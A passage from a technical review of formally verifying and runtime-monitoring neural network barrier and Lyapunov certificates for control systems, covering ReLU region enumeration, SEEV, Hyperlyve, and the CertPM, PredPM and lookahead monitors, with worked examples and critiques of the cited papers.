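| Region | Active neurons | N(x) |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | none | 1.2 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | ReLU(x) | 1.2 − 2x |
| x ≥ 0.5 | both | x − 0.3 |

Two neurons could have four activation patterns, but the one where only ReLU(x − 0.5) is active never occurs because it would require x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5 at once.

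In a deeper network, the linear function for a pattern comes from deleting the inactive neurons and dropping the ReLU from the active ones. What remains is a product of matrices. For two hidden layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and output weights ω, the gradient on the region is

w = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ ω,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The same calculation gives the region itself. With the pattern of the earlier layers fixed, every pre-activation is linear in x, so each neuron contributes one linear inequality: at least zero if the neuron is active, at most zero if it is not. The region is therefore a polyhedron, and a linear program can tell whether it contains any states. States on a border belong to the regions on both sides. Henzinger and colleagues call a neuron unstable at a state where its pre-activation is exactly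 zero.

### Checking only the boundary

The barrier function of the running example has a simple ReLU counterpart:

B(x) = 0.8 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals 0.8 − |x|. It is at least 0.3 on the initial states and at most −0.1 on the unsafe ones. At x = 0.8 its gradient is −1 and the closed-loop system moves at −0.8 + 0.512 = −0.288, so B changes at the rate 0.288. At x = −0.8 both signs flip and the rate is again 0.288. These two numbers complete the proof of safety.

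Checking two states is enough because B is continuous, so a run can't go from positive to negative values of B without passing through zero. Only the direction in which the system moves there matters, and α has no effect because α(0) = 0. A region where B stays positive or negative needs no derivative check, and neither does the kink at x = 0, where B is 0.8.

The first section showed that such an argument can fail if the gradient vanishes on the boundary. A ReLU network B has a constant gradient on each region that B = 0 crosses, so the gradient can vanish there only if B is zero on the whole region. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, rule this out by assuming that B is positive everywhere inside the set B ≥ 0 and zero only on its boundary. They prove that a fixed closed-loop system keeps the set invariant if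 and only if w·F(x) ≥ 0 at the boundary states of every region that B = 0 crosses or follows along a whole side.

They also reduce the other two conditions to the boundary. Suppose the unsafe set is connected, B is negative at one unsafe state, and no unsafe state has B = 0. Then B is negative on the entire unsafe set, because it would have to pass through zero to become positive. In the running example the unsafe set has two parts, so the sign of B must be checked at one state in each part.

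### Where several regions meet

In two or more dimensions, the boundary consists of flat pieces that join at edges and corners. Take B(x, y) = 1 − |x| − |y|, a network with four ReLUs. The set B ≥ 0 is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). Let the system be

dx/dt = 0.5, dy/dt = u, with |u| ≤ 1.

On the upper right edge, the gradient is (−1, −1) and B changes at the rate −0.5 − u, so the condition requires u ≤ −0.5. On the lower right edge, the gradient is (−1, 1), so the condition requires u ≥ 0.5. Each edge passes when checked on its own, with u = −1 on the upper edge and u = 1 on the lower edge. But both conditions apply at the corner (1, 0), and no single input satisfies both.

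A verifier that did not check the corner would wrongly accept B. The diamond is not a safe set, because x grows at a rate of 0.5 whatever the input, so every run leaves the diamond within four units of time.

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give a similar example with the same diamond, in which even unlimited inputs do not help. Their exact condition is that at every boundary state there is an adjoining region and a permitted input such that

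- the system moves into that region or along its border, and
- B does not decrease there.

At (1, 0), moving into the upper region takes u ≥ 0, which contradicts u ≤ −0.5. The lower region fails in the same way, so the exact condition correctly rejects B. (Henzinger and colleagues restate the condition with one activation pattern for the whole boundary. Read literally, that would reject even the running example, whose two boundary points lie in different regions. The pattern has to be free to vary with the state.)

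The condition needs only one suitable region, so at a corner that points inwards the verifier can prove that safe inputs exist even when no continuous controller can provide them. Keep the same dynamics and let B(x, y) = |y| − x. The states to avoid, where B < 0, now form a wedge with its tip at the origin. At the tip, u = 1 takes the run along the upper side of the wedge and u = −1 takes it along the lower side, and either is enough for the condition to hold. However close the state is to the tip, though, the upper side needs u ≥ 0.5 and the lower side needs u ≤ −0.5. A controller that avoids the wedge must therefore jump at the tip, so the closed loop lacks the local Lipschitz continuity that the safety proofs require.

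If the controller is fixed and continuous, corners need no separate check, because the input at a corner is a single number. If that input violates the condition for one side, the inputs at nearby states on that side's flat piece violate it too, and the ordinary check finds the violation there. With u = 0 in the diamond, for example, B changes at the rate −0.5 along both right-hand edges. This is why the theorem by Ren and colleagues involves only single regions. They count 2ᵏ − 1 combinations of k regions that share a point. The 2023 method may have to check these combinations, whereas theirs checks at most k regions.

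### SEEV, step by step

The 2023 conditions are exact but slow to check. *SEEV* (Synthesis with Efficient Exact Verification), by Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), introduced a faster verification procedure for control barrier functions.

1. **Find a starting region.** Take an unsafe state with B < 0 and an initial state with B > 0. Somewhere on the line between them B is zero. Halve the segment repeatedly, and at each midpoint use a linear program to look for a state with B = 0 in the midpoint's activation region. Stop at the first region that has one.
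2. **Follow the boundary.** For each region found, flip one neuron at a time. A linear program looks for a state in the region where B is zero and that neuron's pre-activation is zero too. If there is one, the region on the other side of that border joins the queue, and another linear program confirms that it contains a state with B = 0. The search is breadth-first and ends when the queue is empty.
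3. **Check each region for unsafe states.** Let h be the function that is negative exactly at the unsafe states. Minimise h over the part of the boundary in the region. A negative minimum means that the boundary contains an unsafe state.
4. **Check each flat piece.** At every state on the piece, take the permitted input that raises B fastest, and minimise the resulting rate over the piece. A negative minimum is a counterexample.
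5. **Check the corners.** List the groups of regions that share a boundary state, and test the exact condition there.

The paper calls the regions "hyperplanes" and the places where they meet "hinges".

Step 2 saves time because it needs only one linear program per neuron for each region, instead of a search through all conceivable patterns. Step 4 is often easy too. If each input lies between −1 and 1, the fastest rate is w·f(x) plus the absolute values of the entries of w·g(x). On the right-hand edges of the diamond this is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so both edges pass. If the dynamics are linear, minimising this rate takes little computation. For general nonlinear dynamics the minimisation remains hard, but it covers only one small polyhedron, and the network is reduced to a constant vector.

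Step 5 can take the most computation because the number of groups grows quickly. In six dimensions, five switching surfaces can cross at one boundary state, so 32 regions meet there. SEEV therefore tries two shortcuts before solving the full problem. If B increases in every adjoining region with zero input, the corner passes. It also passes if inputs are unlimited and some input pushes B in the same direction in all adjoining regions, because a large enough push works in every region. Neither shortcut applies at the corner (1, 0) of the diamond, because B falls at a rate of 0.5 with zero input and u pushes B in opposite directions on the two sides. In the experiments, the shortcuts settled most cases.

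The conditions are exact, but the solver's answers may be weaker. SEEV's safety theorem relies on dReal for the nonlinear problems in steps 3 to 5, so a reported counterexample may only come close to violating a condition. When the dynamics are polynomial, Ren and colleagues can use an exact solver such as Z3, which gives a definite answer either way. For other dynamics, they first run an ordinary optimiser, whose negative values are genuine counterexamples, and call dReal only if it finds none.

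### When the boundary is not connected

The walk in step 2 reaches only the part of the boundary connected to its starting point. It therefore misses part of the boundary even in the running example, where the boundary consists of the two separate points ±0.8. A walk that starts at x = 0.8 can cross into the next region only where B is zero on the shared border. The only border is at x = 0, where B is 0.8, so the walk stops without examining x = −0.8.

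Zhang, Gao and colleagues assume that the initial set and the unsafe region are each connected, and they work with the component of the boundary that separates the two. They say this loses no generality, since one can repeat the procedure for every component of the two sets. Repeating it works for the running example, where a second search from the unsafe states on the left finds x = −0.8.

Even if the initial and unsafe sets are each connected, the enumeration can miss part of the boundary when the trained network's zero level set is disconnected. Suppose that a two-dimensional system has an initial state at x = 0 and an unsafe state at x = 3 on the same horizontal line. Between them, from x = 1 to x = 1.6, the network has a small pocket of negative values that contains no unsafe states. The first midpoint, x = 1.5, is in the pocket, so the bisection can end at the pocket's edge. The walk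 then goes once around the pocket and stops, without checking the outer boundary, where runs would enter the unsafe region. Ren and colleagues explicitly state that their enumeration theorem requires a connected zero level set.

The 2023 method searched the whole state space with boxes, so it does not need this assumption, but it is much slower. On an eight-dimensional benchmark, it had not finished after three hours, while SEEV took at most 22.4 seconds. A user who wants SEEV's speed should at least start it from many pairs of states and compare the boundary components it finds, though this sampling can still miss a component.

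### Hyperlyve and Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function must be positive and decreasing throughout a region, so checking one level set is not enough. Hyperlyve, the verifier by Yarbrough and colleagues, enumerates every activation region in a convex domain around the target. Because the domain is convex, a chain of neighbouring regions links any two of them, so the connectedness problem does not arise.

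V is linear on each region, so its minimum there is at a vertex. Hyperlyve therefore proves that V is positive by evaluating it at every vertex except the target. The target must also be a vertex, because a linear function has no isolated minimum in the interior of a region. Training guarantees this by fixing the first layer's biases at zero, so that all of that layer's switching surfaces pass through the target.

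Enumeration is harder when several neurons switch on the same surface, as ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) do at x = 0. Hyperlyve flips all of these neurons together when it crosses the surface. RPM, a competing tool, returned incorrect results on networks with many surfaces through the target.

For the decrease condition, the gradient of V is constant on each region, so only the dynamics need bounding. Hyperlyve does this by applying linear bounds with splitting to the true nonlinear dynamics. A kink at the target also helps numerically. In the running example, V(x) = |x| falls at the rate |x|(1 − x²), whereas x² falls at 2x²(1 − x²). At x = 0.001 these rates are about 0.001 and 0.000002, so the ReLU function |x| gives a far larger margin close to the target. Hyperlyve can therefore exclude only a box extending 10⁻⁶ from the target in each direction, compared with a radius of about 10⁻⁴ for Fossil and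 10⁻² for LyZNet, another tool based on dReal. The proof doesn't cover what happens inside the box.

As with a barrier function and a fixed controller, the borders between regions need no separate test. Hyperlyve proves a strictly negative bound on each region including its edges, and a run on a border always continues into one of the adjoining regions or along their common side. The paper's theorem makes the slightly stronger claim that strict decrease in the open interiors is enough for convergence. Its proof relies on the claim that a run staying on the borders at constant V would have to follow a path with sharp corners, which smooth dynamics cannot do. This claim fails in four or more dimensions, where a flat border has room for a smooth loop on which V is constant. The algorithm is unaffected because it could never prove a strictly negative bound for regions next to such a loop.

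The enumeration runs in parallel. The first layer cuts the domain into cells and the next layer cuts each cell independently, so processors can work on different cells without sharing a list. On a 64-core machine, Hyperlyve enumerated 6,370,164 regions of an eight-dimensional network with two layers of 256 neurons in 940 seconds, while both competing tools reached the one-hour limit. That network was a controller for an aircraft that has to join another in formation, and the experiment listed its regions without verifying a certificate. The advertised speedup of more than 150 times is over one tool, Relucent, on a five-dimensional aircraft collision-avoidance network. RPM was 44 times slower than Hyperlyve on that network and faster on two smaller ones.

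The times for verifying valid Lyapunov functions are more relevant for certificates. The competitors, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck, received the whole domain as one problem and could use a graphics card.

| System | State variables | Hyperlyve | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 3 | 11.7 s | 32.7 s | 8.4 s |
| Robot arm with two joints | 4 | 143.2 s | timeout | timeout |
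| Epidemic model | 5 | 3.2 s | 139.7 s | timeout |
| Epidemic model | 7 to 10 | 3.2–3.3 s | timeout | timeout |

Hyperlyve also returns a counterexample for every region that fails, which gives the learner more counterexamples to train on. For an early, invalid candidate on the Lorenz system, all three tools found a counterexample in about two seconds, and Hyperlyve had collected 221 after twelve seconds.

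### Why the number of regions sets the limit

The difficulty of verification depends more on the number of regions and how difficult the dynamics are in each one than on the dimension. The ten-dimensional epidemic model is less of a breakthrough for high dimensions than it seems, because its Lyapunov function had three layers of eight neurons and only 107 regions. The robot arm has four state variables but 3,010 regions, and the full loop of training and verification took 53 minutes.

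A network with m neurons has up to 2ᵐ activation patterns, though most are empty. For random networks with d inputs, the expected number of regions grows roughly as mᵈ/d!, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the regions by about four with two inputs and by about 64 with six.

Checking only the boundary reduces the number of regions, but that number still grows with network size. In SEEV's six-dimensional satellite benchmark, with the weakest setting of a training penalty described below, a network with two layers of eight neurons had 2,753 boundary regions. With layers of sixteen, it had 204,175, or 74 times as many. But in two dimensions, a network with layers of 512 neurons had 15 boundary regions, and SEEV verified it in 3.3 seconds.

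Run times reported by Ren and colleagues show the same growth. On a six-dimensional nonlinear system, their method took under six minutes for two layers of eight neurons, 33 minutes for layers of ten and 8.6 hours for layers of twelve. Better code raises the practical size limit by a few neurons per layer. Linear bounds can sometimes handle larger networks because they can verify a box containing thousands of regions in one step, but they may give an inconclusive answer.

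Training can also reduce the number of regions. SEEV adds a penalty to the loss that makes nearby states on the boundary share the same activation pattern. Because a pattern of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, the penalty replaces each entry with a steep sigmoid. It then groups the training states near B = 0 into clusters and penalises differences within each cluster. On the satellite benchmark with four layers of eight neurons, the strongest setting reduced the boundary regions from 6,371 to 627, and the certified set covered as much of the safe region as before. With two layers of sixteen, it reduced them from 204,175 to 13,930. The verifier always timed out on networks of that size trained without the penalty, so there is no verified baseline for comparison.

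## Checking the certificate at the states a run visits

Offline verifiers do most of their work on states that the system never visits. A runtime monitor evaluates the certificate's conditions only at the states the system visits. This takes a few network evaluations per observation, however many activation regions the network has, and needs no model of the dynamics, but the verdict covers far less than an offline proof. Yu and colleagues know of no earlier method that monitored a controller through its certificate.

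### Why an alarm can come before the unsafe state

A monitor that only watches for unsafe states needs no certificate, but it is useless as a warning because it raises the alarm only when the system has already entered one.

A barrier function gives earlier signals. Suppose the initial-set and unsafe-set conditions hold and a run starts with B > 0. B is negative at every unsafe state and changes continuously along the run, so it must reach zero before the run becomes unsafe. The derivative condition must fail even earlier, because while it holds, B stays above b(0)e⁻ᵗ and is therefore positive (with α(s) = s, as in the first section). A monitor that evaluated the conditions exactly and at every instant would therefore raise an alarm before every safety violation, but this argument doesn't guarantee a minimum warning time.

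### A false certificate that raises no alarm

Take the running example dx/dt = −x + x³ with the initial states |x| ≤ 0.5, but let the unsafe states be those with |x| > 1.3. Someone proposes the certificate

B(x) = 1.44 − x²,

which is at least zero for |x| ≤ 1.2. B is at least 1.19 on the initial states and below −0.25 on the unsafe ones, so only the derivative condition is in doubt. With α(s) = s, its left-hand side is

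1.44 + x² − 2x⁴.

This is negative for every |x| above about 1.065. At x = 1.1 it is −0.28, so an offline verifier would reject the certificate.

A monitor on runs from the initial states never finds the fault that makes the certificate invalid, however many runs it checks. Those runs all converge to zero, so they stay within |x| ≤ 0.5, where the expression is at least 1.44.

Now suppose that a gust of wind or an operator error starts the system at x = 1.01, outside the initial set. The run drifts away from zero, and the derivative condition fails after 0.90 seconds, near x = 1.065. B turns negative at 1.37 seconds, and the run becomes unsafe at 1.52 seconds. An exact monitor of the derivative condition therefore gives 0.62 seconds of warning, while one that checks only the sign of B gives 0.15 seconds.

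If the monitor has raised no alarm by time t, the conditions held at the states it checked. If it also checked the conditions exactly and without gaps, and the unsafe-set condition is true, the run has been safe so far. The absence of an alarm proves nothing about other runs or about the certificate at states the monitor did not check. It also proves little about the rest of the same run, as the first 0.90 seconds of the run from 1.01 show.

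The false certificate can still be useful, because it is wrong only at states that runs from the initial states never reach. Henzinger and colleagues remark that even an incorrect certificate may be enough on a limited part of the state space. But someone still has to establish which part that is, and the absence of alarms during a run is not enough to establish it.

### Refuting a stability condition

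No finite recording can refute asymptotic stability, because the system might still converge to its target later, however far it has strayed. But the conditions on a Lyapunov function apply to each state separately, so a single observation can show that one is violated.

Suppose someone claims that V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function for the running example on |x| ≤ 1.2. On the run from x = 1.01, V increases from the start, so an exact monitor can raise an alarm immediately. The alarm refutes the claim about V, but it does not by itself refute stability. For example, the energy of the damped pendulum from the first section fails the strict decrease condition, yet the pendulum comes to rest.

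### The certificate policy monitor

Yu and colleagues built two monitors. The simpler one, CertPM (for "certificate policy monitor"), raises an alarm for a barrier function in any of four cases:

- The observed state is unsafe.
- The state is an initial state, but B is negative there.
- B is negative at the state, whether or not the state is unsafe.
- B is at least zero, but the estimated derivative condition fails.

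A negative B at an observed state shows that the run has left the set B ≥ 0. If the run started with B > 0, the derivative condition must have failed on the way, possibly between two observations. The paper describes a negative B as a violation of the unsafe-set condition, which isn't quite right, because that condition requires B to be negative at unsafe states and allows it to be negative elsewhere.

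For a Lyapunov function, CertPM checks that V is zero at the target, that V is never negative, and that V falls wherever it is positive. As written, these tests accept the function that is zero everywhere, because the monitor flags only V < 0, while the definition also forbids V = 0 away from the target. In the paper's training loss, the terms for the target and for the decrease of V are also zero for this function. Flagging V = 0 away from the target as well would catch this case.

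### The error of a finite difference

The derivative condition contains the Lie derivative, which depends on dynamics that CertPM does not know. The monitor therefore waits for the next observation and computes

Dₙ = (B(xₙ₊₁) − B(xₙ)) / Δt,

where Δt is the time between the two. It reports a violation at xₙ if B(xₙ) ≥ 0 and Dₙ + B(xₙ) < 0.

Taylor's theorem gives the error. Write b(t) for the value of B along the run, and suppose that its second time derivative is at most M in absolute value. Then

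b(t + Δt) = b(t) + b′(t)Δt + ½b″(r)Δt²

for some time r between t and t + Δt. Subtracting b(t) and dividing by Δt shows that Dₙ differs from the true Lie derivative b′(t) by ½b″(r)Δt, which is at most MΔt/2. The measured value Dₙ + B(xₙ) therefore has three possible meanings:

- If it is at least MΔt/2, the condition holds at xₙ.
- If it is below −MΔt/2, the condition fails at xₙ.
- If it lies in between, the measurement doesn't settle the matter.

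CertPM draws its line at zero, so a small positive value counts as a pass although it is inconclusive.

This hardly matters for a smooth certificate. For the valid B(x) = 0.64 − x² from the first section, M is below 0.39 on the set |x| ≤ 0.8, so the error at Δt = 0.1 is at most 0.02. The left-hand side of the condition is at least 0.46 on that set, so every measured pass there is conclusive.

For the rippled certificate, 0.64 − x² + 0.1 sin²(10πx), M is about 30, so the error at Δt = 0.1 can be as large as 1.5. At x = 0.725 the true value of the condition is −0.42, which is a violation. But in 0.1 units of time the system moves to x ≈ 0.69, past the low point of the ripple at x = 0.7 and up its other side, so the measured value is +0.27. CertPM would therefore pass a state that an offline verifier could return as a counterexample. With Δt = 0.01 the error is at most 0.15 and the measured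 value is −0.41, so the violation is certain.

To compute M one needs bounds on the sizes of ∇B and F, say G and S, and Lipschitz constants for both, L_∇B and L_F. Then

M = (G·L_F + S·L_∇B)·S.

Yu and colleagues give an error bound of this form but call one of its constants the Lipschitz constant of B, when it should be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient of B. In the rippled example, their formula as written puts the error at under 0.5, but the actual error at x = 0.725 is 0.68. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, define the constants on the gradient. Their margin also lacks the factor ½, because it covers every moment between two observations and not only the first.

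A more basic difficulty is that M depends on the dynamics, and CertPM is meant for systems whose dynamics are unknown. Without outside knowledge of how fast the system can change, nobody can tell which measured passes are conclusive. If B is a ReLU network, the bound also fails whenever the run crosses a kink, because b′ can jump there.

Observing more often reduces the error only up to a point. Qin, Sun and Fan (2022) use the same quotient in *SABLAS*, a method for training controllers and barrier functions together without an exact model, and warn that measurement noise may dominate the quotient on physical robots. An error of up to η in each value of B adds up to 2η/Δt to the quotient's error, and this term grows as Δt shrinks. The total error bound, MΔt/2 + 2η/Δt, is smallest at Δt = 2√(η/M), where it equals 2√(ηM). For the rippled certificate with η = 0.001, the best spacing is about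 0.012, and the error can still reach 0.35.

Waiting for another observation also delays the alarm. With Δt = 0.1 seconds, the warning time for the false certificate drops from 0.62 seconds to between 0.46 and 0.56 seconds, depending on when the observations are made.

The system keeps moving between observations, and a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers a metre in 0.1 seconds. Rickard and colleagues note that a run may violate the safety property between two sampled states that both appear safe. The bound M helps here too, because b can fall at most MΔt²/8 below the smaller of two neighbouring values. In the rippled example that is 0.0375, so if B exceeds this at both observations, it was positive throughout the interval.

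### The predictive policy monitor

CertPM judges states that the system has already reached. The other monitor, PredPM (for "predictive policy monitor"), handles only safety properties and estimates how much time is left before something goes wrong. After each observation it computes three times:

- v_U, the time until the system reaches an unsafe state,
- v_S, the time until B becomes negative,
- v_N, the time until the derivative condition fails.

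Each is the solution of a small optimisation problem. PredPM computes which acceleration, within an assumed maximum, would take the system from its current position and velocity to the bad set soonest. Suppose a drone is 10 metres from an obstacle and approaching it at 4 metres per second. At constant velocity it would collide after 2.5 seconds. If it can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, the shortest possible time is 1.74 seconds.

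This estimate assumes the worst possible accelerations rather than predicting what the controller will do, so PredPM may warn about a drone that is about to turn away. An exact solution would never overestimate the time left if the acceleration limit is right. But PredPM approximates the solution by gradient descent over discrete time steps. If the search misses the fastest route to the bad set, the estimate is too long and the warning comes late.

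In *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024) instead predict the system's motion by fitting a polynomial to the last few observed states and extrapolating it. The error bound grows with a power of the prediction time. A later approach checks every state that the system could reach within a given time.

The user gives PredPM a threshold for each of the three times, ξ_U, ξ_S and ξ_N. The paper is inconsistent about how these thresholds work. In its description, the monitor warns if an estimated time is below its threshold, which makes sense because little time left means danger. The formal rule reverses the inequality and raises the alarm if v_U > ξ_U, v_S > ξ_S or v_N > ξ_N. Taken literally, that rule would raise the alarm when a drone had a minute to spare but not when it was about to collide. To make the monitor less sensitive, the appendix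 recommends raising ξ_N, which fits the formal rule, while the discussion of the experiments recommends lowering it.

The results fit the version with "below", because higher thresholds produced more alarms. Thresholds of 2, 2 and 0 led to 1,000 reported violations, while 0, 0 and −1 led to 146. The negative threshold makes sense if a negative time means that the system is already in the bad set, which is how the paper reads its plots. "Below" is therefore the version to use when reimplementing PredPM.

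Yu and colleagues plot the three estimates along one drone run and one ship run as evidence that PredPM predicts trouble. v_S becomes negative before v_U does, as it should if PredPM works as a predictor. They do not report how often the warnings were right or how much time they left to react.

### Retraining on what the monitor finds

The flagged states can serve as training data, as a verifier's counterexamples do. The repair procedure samples initial states, runs the system from each, and stores every state the monitor flags. It sorts these states into three sets, one for each condition on B, and retrains the networks on the same kind of loss as before. The user can retrain the controller and the certificate together, or only the certificate. The procedure repeats until the monitor finds no more violations.

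Retraining changes the function that the monitor evaluates, so it has to wait until the run ends. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), which covers monitoring for systems with random disturbances, explicitly allows updates only between episodes.

The sorting leaves out some flagged states. The set for the initial-set condition contains the flagged initial states, the set for the unsafe-set condition the flagged unsafe states, and the set for the derivative condition the flagged states with B ≥ 0. Flagged states with negative B that are neither initial nor unsafe belong to none of these sets. In the false-certificate example, they are the states with |x| between 1.2 and 1.3.

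The larger limitation is that the data come only from states the sampled runs visit. The loop could never repair the false certificate, because runs starting from |x| ≤ 0.5 produce no data that would correct it.

### Repairing a drone controller

The main experiment starts from networks trained with SABLAS. A delivery drone flies through a simulated city among 1,024 other drones, which follow fixed routes. Its state has eight variables, and both the controller and the certificate also receive the states of the eight nearest drones. Each run lasts two minutes, and the monitor observes the drone every 0.1 seconds, or 1,200 times per run.

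Yu and colleagues monitored 1,000 runs, retrained both networks, and evaluated them on 50 more runs. The baseline was the simple monitor, which flags only runs that reach an unsafe state and adds those states to the training data.

| Source of the new data | Time outside the unsafe set | Time meeting the derivative condition | Time with B ≥ 0 | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial networks) | 93.99% | 45.38% | 87.03% | – |
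| Baseline | 96.61% | – | – | 878 |
| CertPM | 99.13% | 90.66% | 100% | 548 |
| PredPM, thresholds 0, 0, −1 | 99.06% | 90.11% | 100% | 146 |
| PredPM, thresholds 0, 1, −5 | 98.67% | 90.12% | 100% | 355 |
| PredPM, thresholds 2, 2, 0 | 99.09% | 91.67% | 100% | 1,000 |

The safety rate in the second column is the share of time spent in safe states, not the share of safe runs. In a two-minute run, the initial controller spent an average of about 7.2 seconds in unsafe states. This fell to about one second after repair with CertPM, and to four with the baseline. The amount of new data doesn't explain the advantage, since PredPM with 146 violations did better than the baseline with 878. States leading up to a collision seem more useful for training than the collisions themselves.

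The safety rates after repair with CertPM and with PredPM differ by at most half a percentage point, on 50 runs and without error bars. These differences are too small to support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that CertPM is slightly better for repairing the controller and PredPM for repairing the barrier function.

The initial networks may also have been easy to improve, since Yu and colleagues say they initialised them with 10,000 state samples, whereas Qin and colleagues collected a million during training. In another test, however, Yu and colleagues repaired Qin and colleagues' published reference networks, this time together with a Lyapunov function, and again report a higher safety rate over 50 runs. With the repaired networks, the drone also reached its target in fewer steps on average.

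The certificate's derivative condition held 45.38% of the time before the repair and up to 91.67% afterwards, which still leaves violations in at least about a twelfth of the flight time. These percentages come from finite differences at a spacing of 0.1 seconds, so some of the passes may be inconclusive. The inputs can also jump when one drone replaces another among the eight nearest, and no bound M covers these jumps.

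After repair with CertPM, the drone was in the set B ≥ 0 100% of the time (fourth column) and in the unsafe set 0.87% of the time. If both figures describe the same runs, B was non-negative at unsafe states, which the unsafe-set condition forbids, so by the paper's own measurements the repaired function is not a valid barrier function. The two rates for the certificate can't reveal this fault, because a constant function B(x) = 1 would score 100% on both without proving anything about safety.

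Lyapunov functions needed more data. For a drone controller and a Lyapunov function V together, Yu and colleagues monitored 25,000 runs and found 3,000 violations. After retraining, V decreased 91.32% of the time, up from 83.13%.

### Repairing a ship's certificate

In the other environment, a ship moves along a river among 32 others. Its state has six variables, and each run has 2,000 observations at the same spacing. The controller trained with SABLAS already had a safety rate close to 100%, but its barrier function violated the conditions much more often. Yu and colleagues therefore retrained only the certificate.

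They monitored 15,000 runs with CertPM for a first round of repair and another 20,000 for a second. On 50 test runs, the repaired certificate produced far fewer violations, both negative values of B and failures of the derivative condition. They show this in a plot that leaves out runs without violations, and they give no totals. The ship's controller stayed the same, so the repair did not make the ship safer, but it brought the certificate closer to proving the safety that the ship already appeared to have.

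Yu and colleagues state that their method provides "no guarantees on the correctness of repaired policies". A repaired controller could be worse than the original, although they saw no such case. They recommend the method for controllers that already have a safety rate of at least 90%.

Runs without alarms can support a weaker, statistical claim. If 1,000 new runs, started independently from the same distribution of initial states, produce no violation, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.3% of runs from that distribution violate the conditions that the monitor checks. The runs must be new because retraining has already fitted the networks to the runs it used.

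Rickard and colleagues derive a bound that accounts for this adaptation. They trained a barrier function on 1,000 sampled runs of a two-dimensional jet engine model and bounded the probability that a new run violates its derivative condition. With 99% confidence, that probability is at most about 1.5%. Their bound also covers the time between observations, but only because they assume known limits on how fast the system and the certificate's gradient can change.

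## When a lookahead monitor is sound

CertPM evaluates the certificate only at states the system has already visited, so its alarms come after a condition has failed. To raise an alarm earlier, a monitor has to check states the system has not yet reached. The exact states are unknown, but it is often possible to compute a region that contains them.

Henzinger and colleagues presented a monitor of this kind at the Runtime Verification conference in September 2025. It has two replaceable parts. A "local abstraction function" takes the states observed so far and a length of time, and returns a region that the run will stay within for that long. A verifier, which can use any of the offline methods, then checks whether the certificate's conditions hold at every state in the region. The monitor runs both parts after every observation and raises an alarm when the verifier rejects a region.

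In the run that starts at x = 1.01, the false certificate B(x) = 1.44 − x² from the previous section violates the derivative condition after 0.90 seconds. If a lookahead monitor observes the system every 0.1 seconds and predicts the run exactly for the next 0.7 seconds, the region it computes at 0.2 seconds already includes the violation. If the check takes at most 0.1 seconds, the alarm comes by 0.3 seconds, about 0.6 seconds before the condition fails.

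The certificate helps when the region contains unsafe states. If it contains none, the run is safe for that long, whatever the values of B. In the running example, the system never moves faster than 0.385 while |x| ≤ 1. Suppose the abstraction function uses only this speed limit. From x = 0.5, the region for the next 1.2 seconds is then the interval from 0.04 to 0.96, which includes unsafe states beyond 0.9. A monitor without a certificate would have to raise an alarm. With B(x) = 0.64 − x², the verifier accepts the region because B is negative at the unsafe states and the derivative condition holds wherever B ≥ 0. The run starts with B > 0, so it can't reach the unsafe states.

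### The theorem and its timing

Write ε for the time between observations and h for the lookahead horizon, which Henzinger and colleagues suggest setting to, say, the time a vehicle needs to stop. The monitor is sound if the absence of an alarm at time t implies that the certificate's conditions hold on the run from the start until t + h. Their theorem gives this result for a monitor whose every check covers 2ε + h, on four premises:

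1. Each region contains the run for the whole time it is meant to cover.
2. Whenever the verifier accepts a region, the conditions hold at every state in it.
3. Each check, including the computation of the region, takes less than ε.
4. A check made before the start has covered the first ε + h of the run.

The extra 2ε comes from delays. Let ε be 0.1 seconds and h be 2 seconds. The result of a check that starts at 5.0 seconds may not arrive until 5.1. The monitor then relies on it until the next result arrives, which may be as late as 5.2. Just before then, the absence of an alarm must still guarantee safety for the next 2 seconds, so the region computed at 5.0 has to reach 7.2. Each check therefore has to cover 2.2 seconds and finish within 0.1.

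| Check starts at | Result arrives by | Monitor relies on it until | Region covers the run until |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the start | 0 s | 0.1 s | 2.1 s |
| 0 s | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 2.2 s |
| 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 2.3 s |
| 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 0.4 s | 2.4 s |

The proof follows the table. Suppose that the monitor has raised no alarm by time t.

- If t is less than ε, the check made before the start covers the run until ε + h, which is later than t + h.
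- Otherwise, let kε be the time of the latest observation. The checks that started at 0, ε, 2ε and so on up to (k − 1)ε have all finished, and the verifier accepted every region.
- Each region contained the run for 2ε + h, and the verifier is right about the regions it accepts. So the conditions hold on the run during each of these periods.
- The periods overlap, and the last one ends at (k + 1)ε + h. Since t is earlier than (k + 1)ε, this is later than t + h.

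(The published proof is an induction that states the coverage at observation k only up to kε + h. That is up to ε too short for the moments between two observations, but the checks do reach far enough, so the theorem stands.)

The theorem's contrapositive guarantees a minimum warning time, which CertPM lacks. If a condition first fails at time T, the monitor must have raised its alarm by T − h. An alarm does not imply that a violation will follow, because the run may never visit the violating state.

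### Where the region comes from

Computing the region is a standard problem given a reliable model and known limits on the control input, but it is much harder without a model. Henzinger and colleagues say that many existing predictive monitoring tools could serve as the abstraction function, and they cite Taylor-based Predictive Monitoring (TPM), the polynomial predictor from the previous section.

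TPM estimates the run's derivatives from differences between the last few observations, then evaluates the resulting Taylor polynomial of degree l at the coming observation times. This gives a list of points, but the theorem requires a region that also contains the run between those times. One could surround each point with a ball whose radius is the prediction error. Henzinger and colleagues bound that error in their paper on TPM, but the bound requires limits on the run's future derivatives up to order l + 1, which an observer of a black box cannot know. The bound also assumes that those derivatives exist, which a ReLU controller does not guarantee, and it includes a remainder of order τ² with an unspecified constant, where τ is the time between observations.

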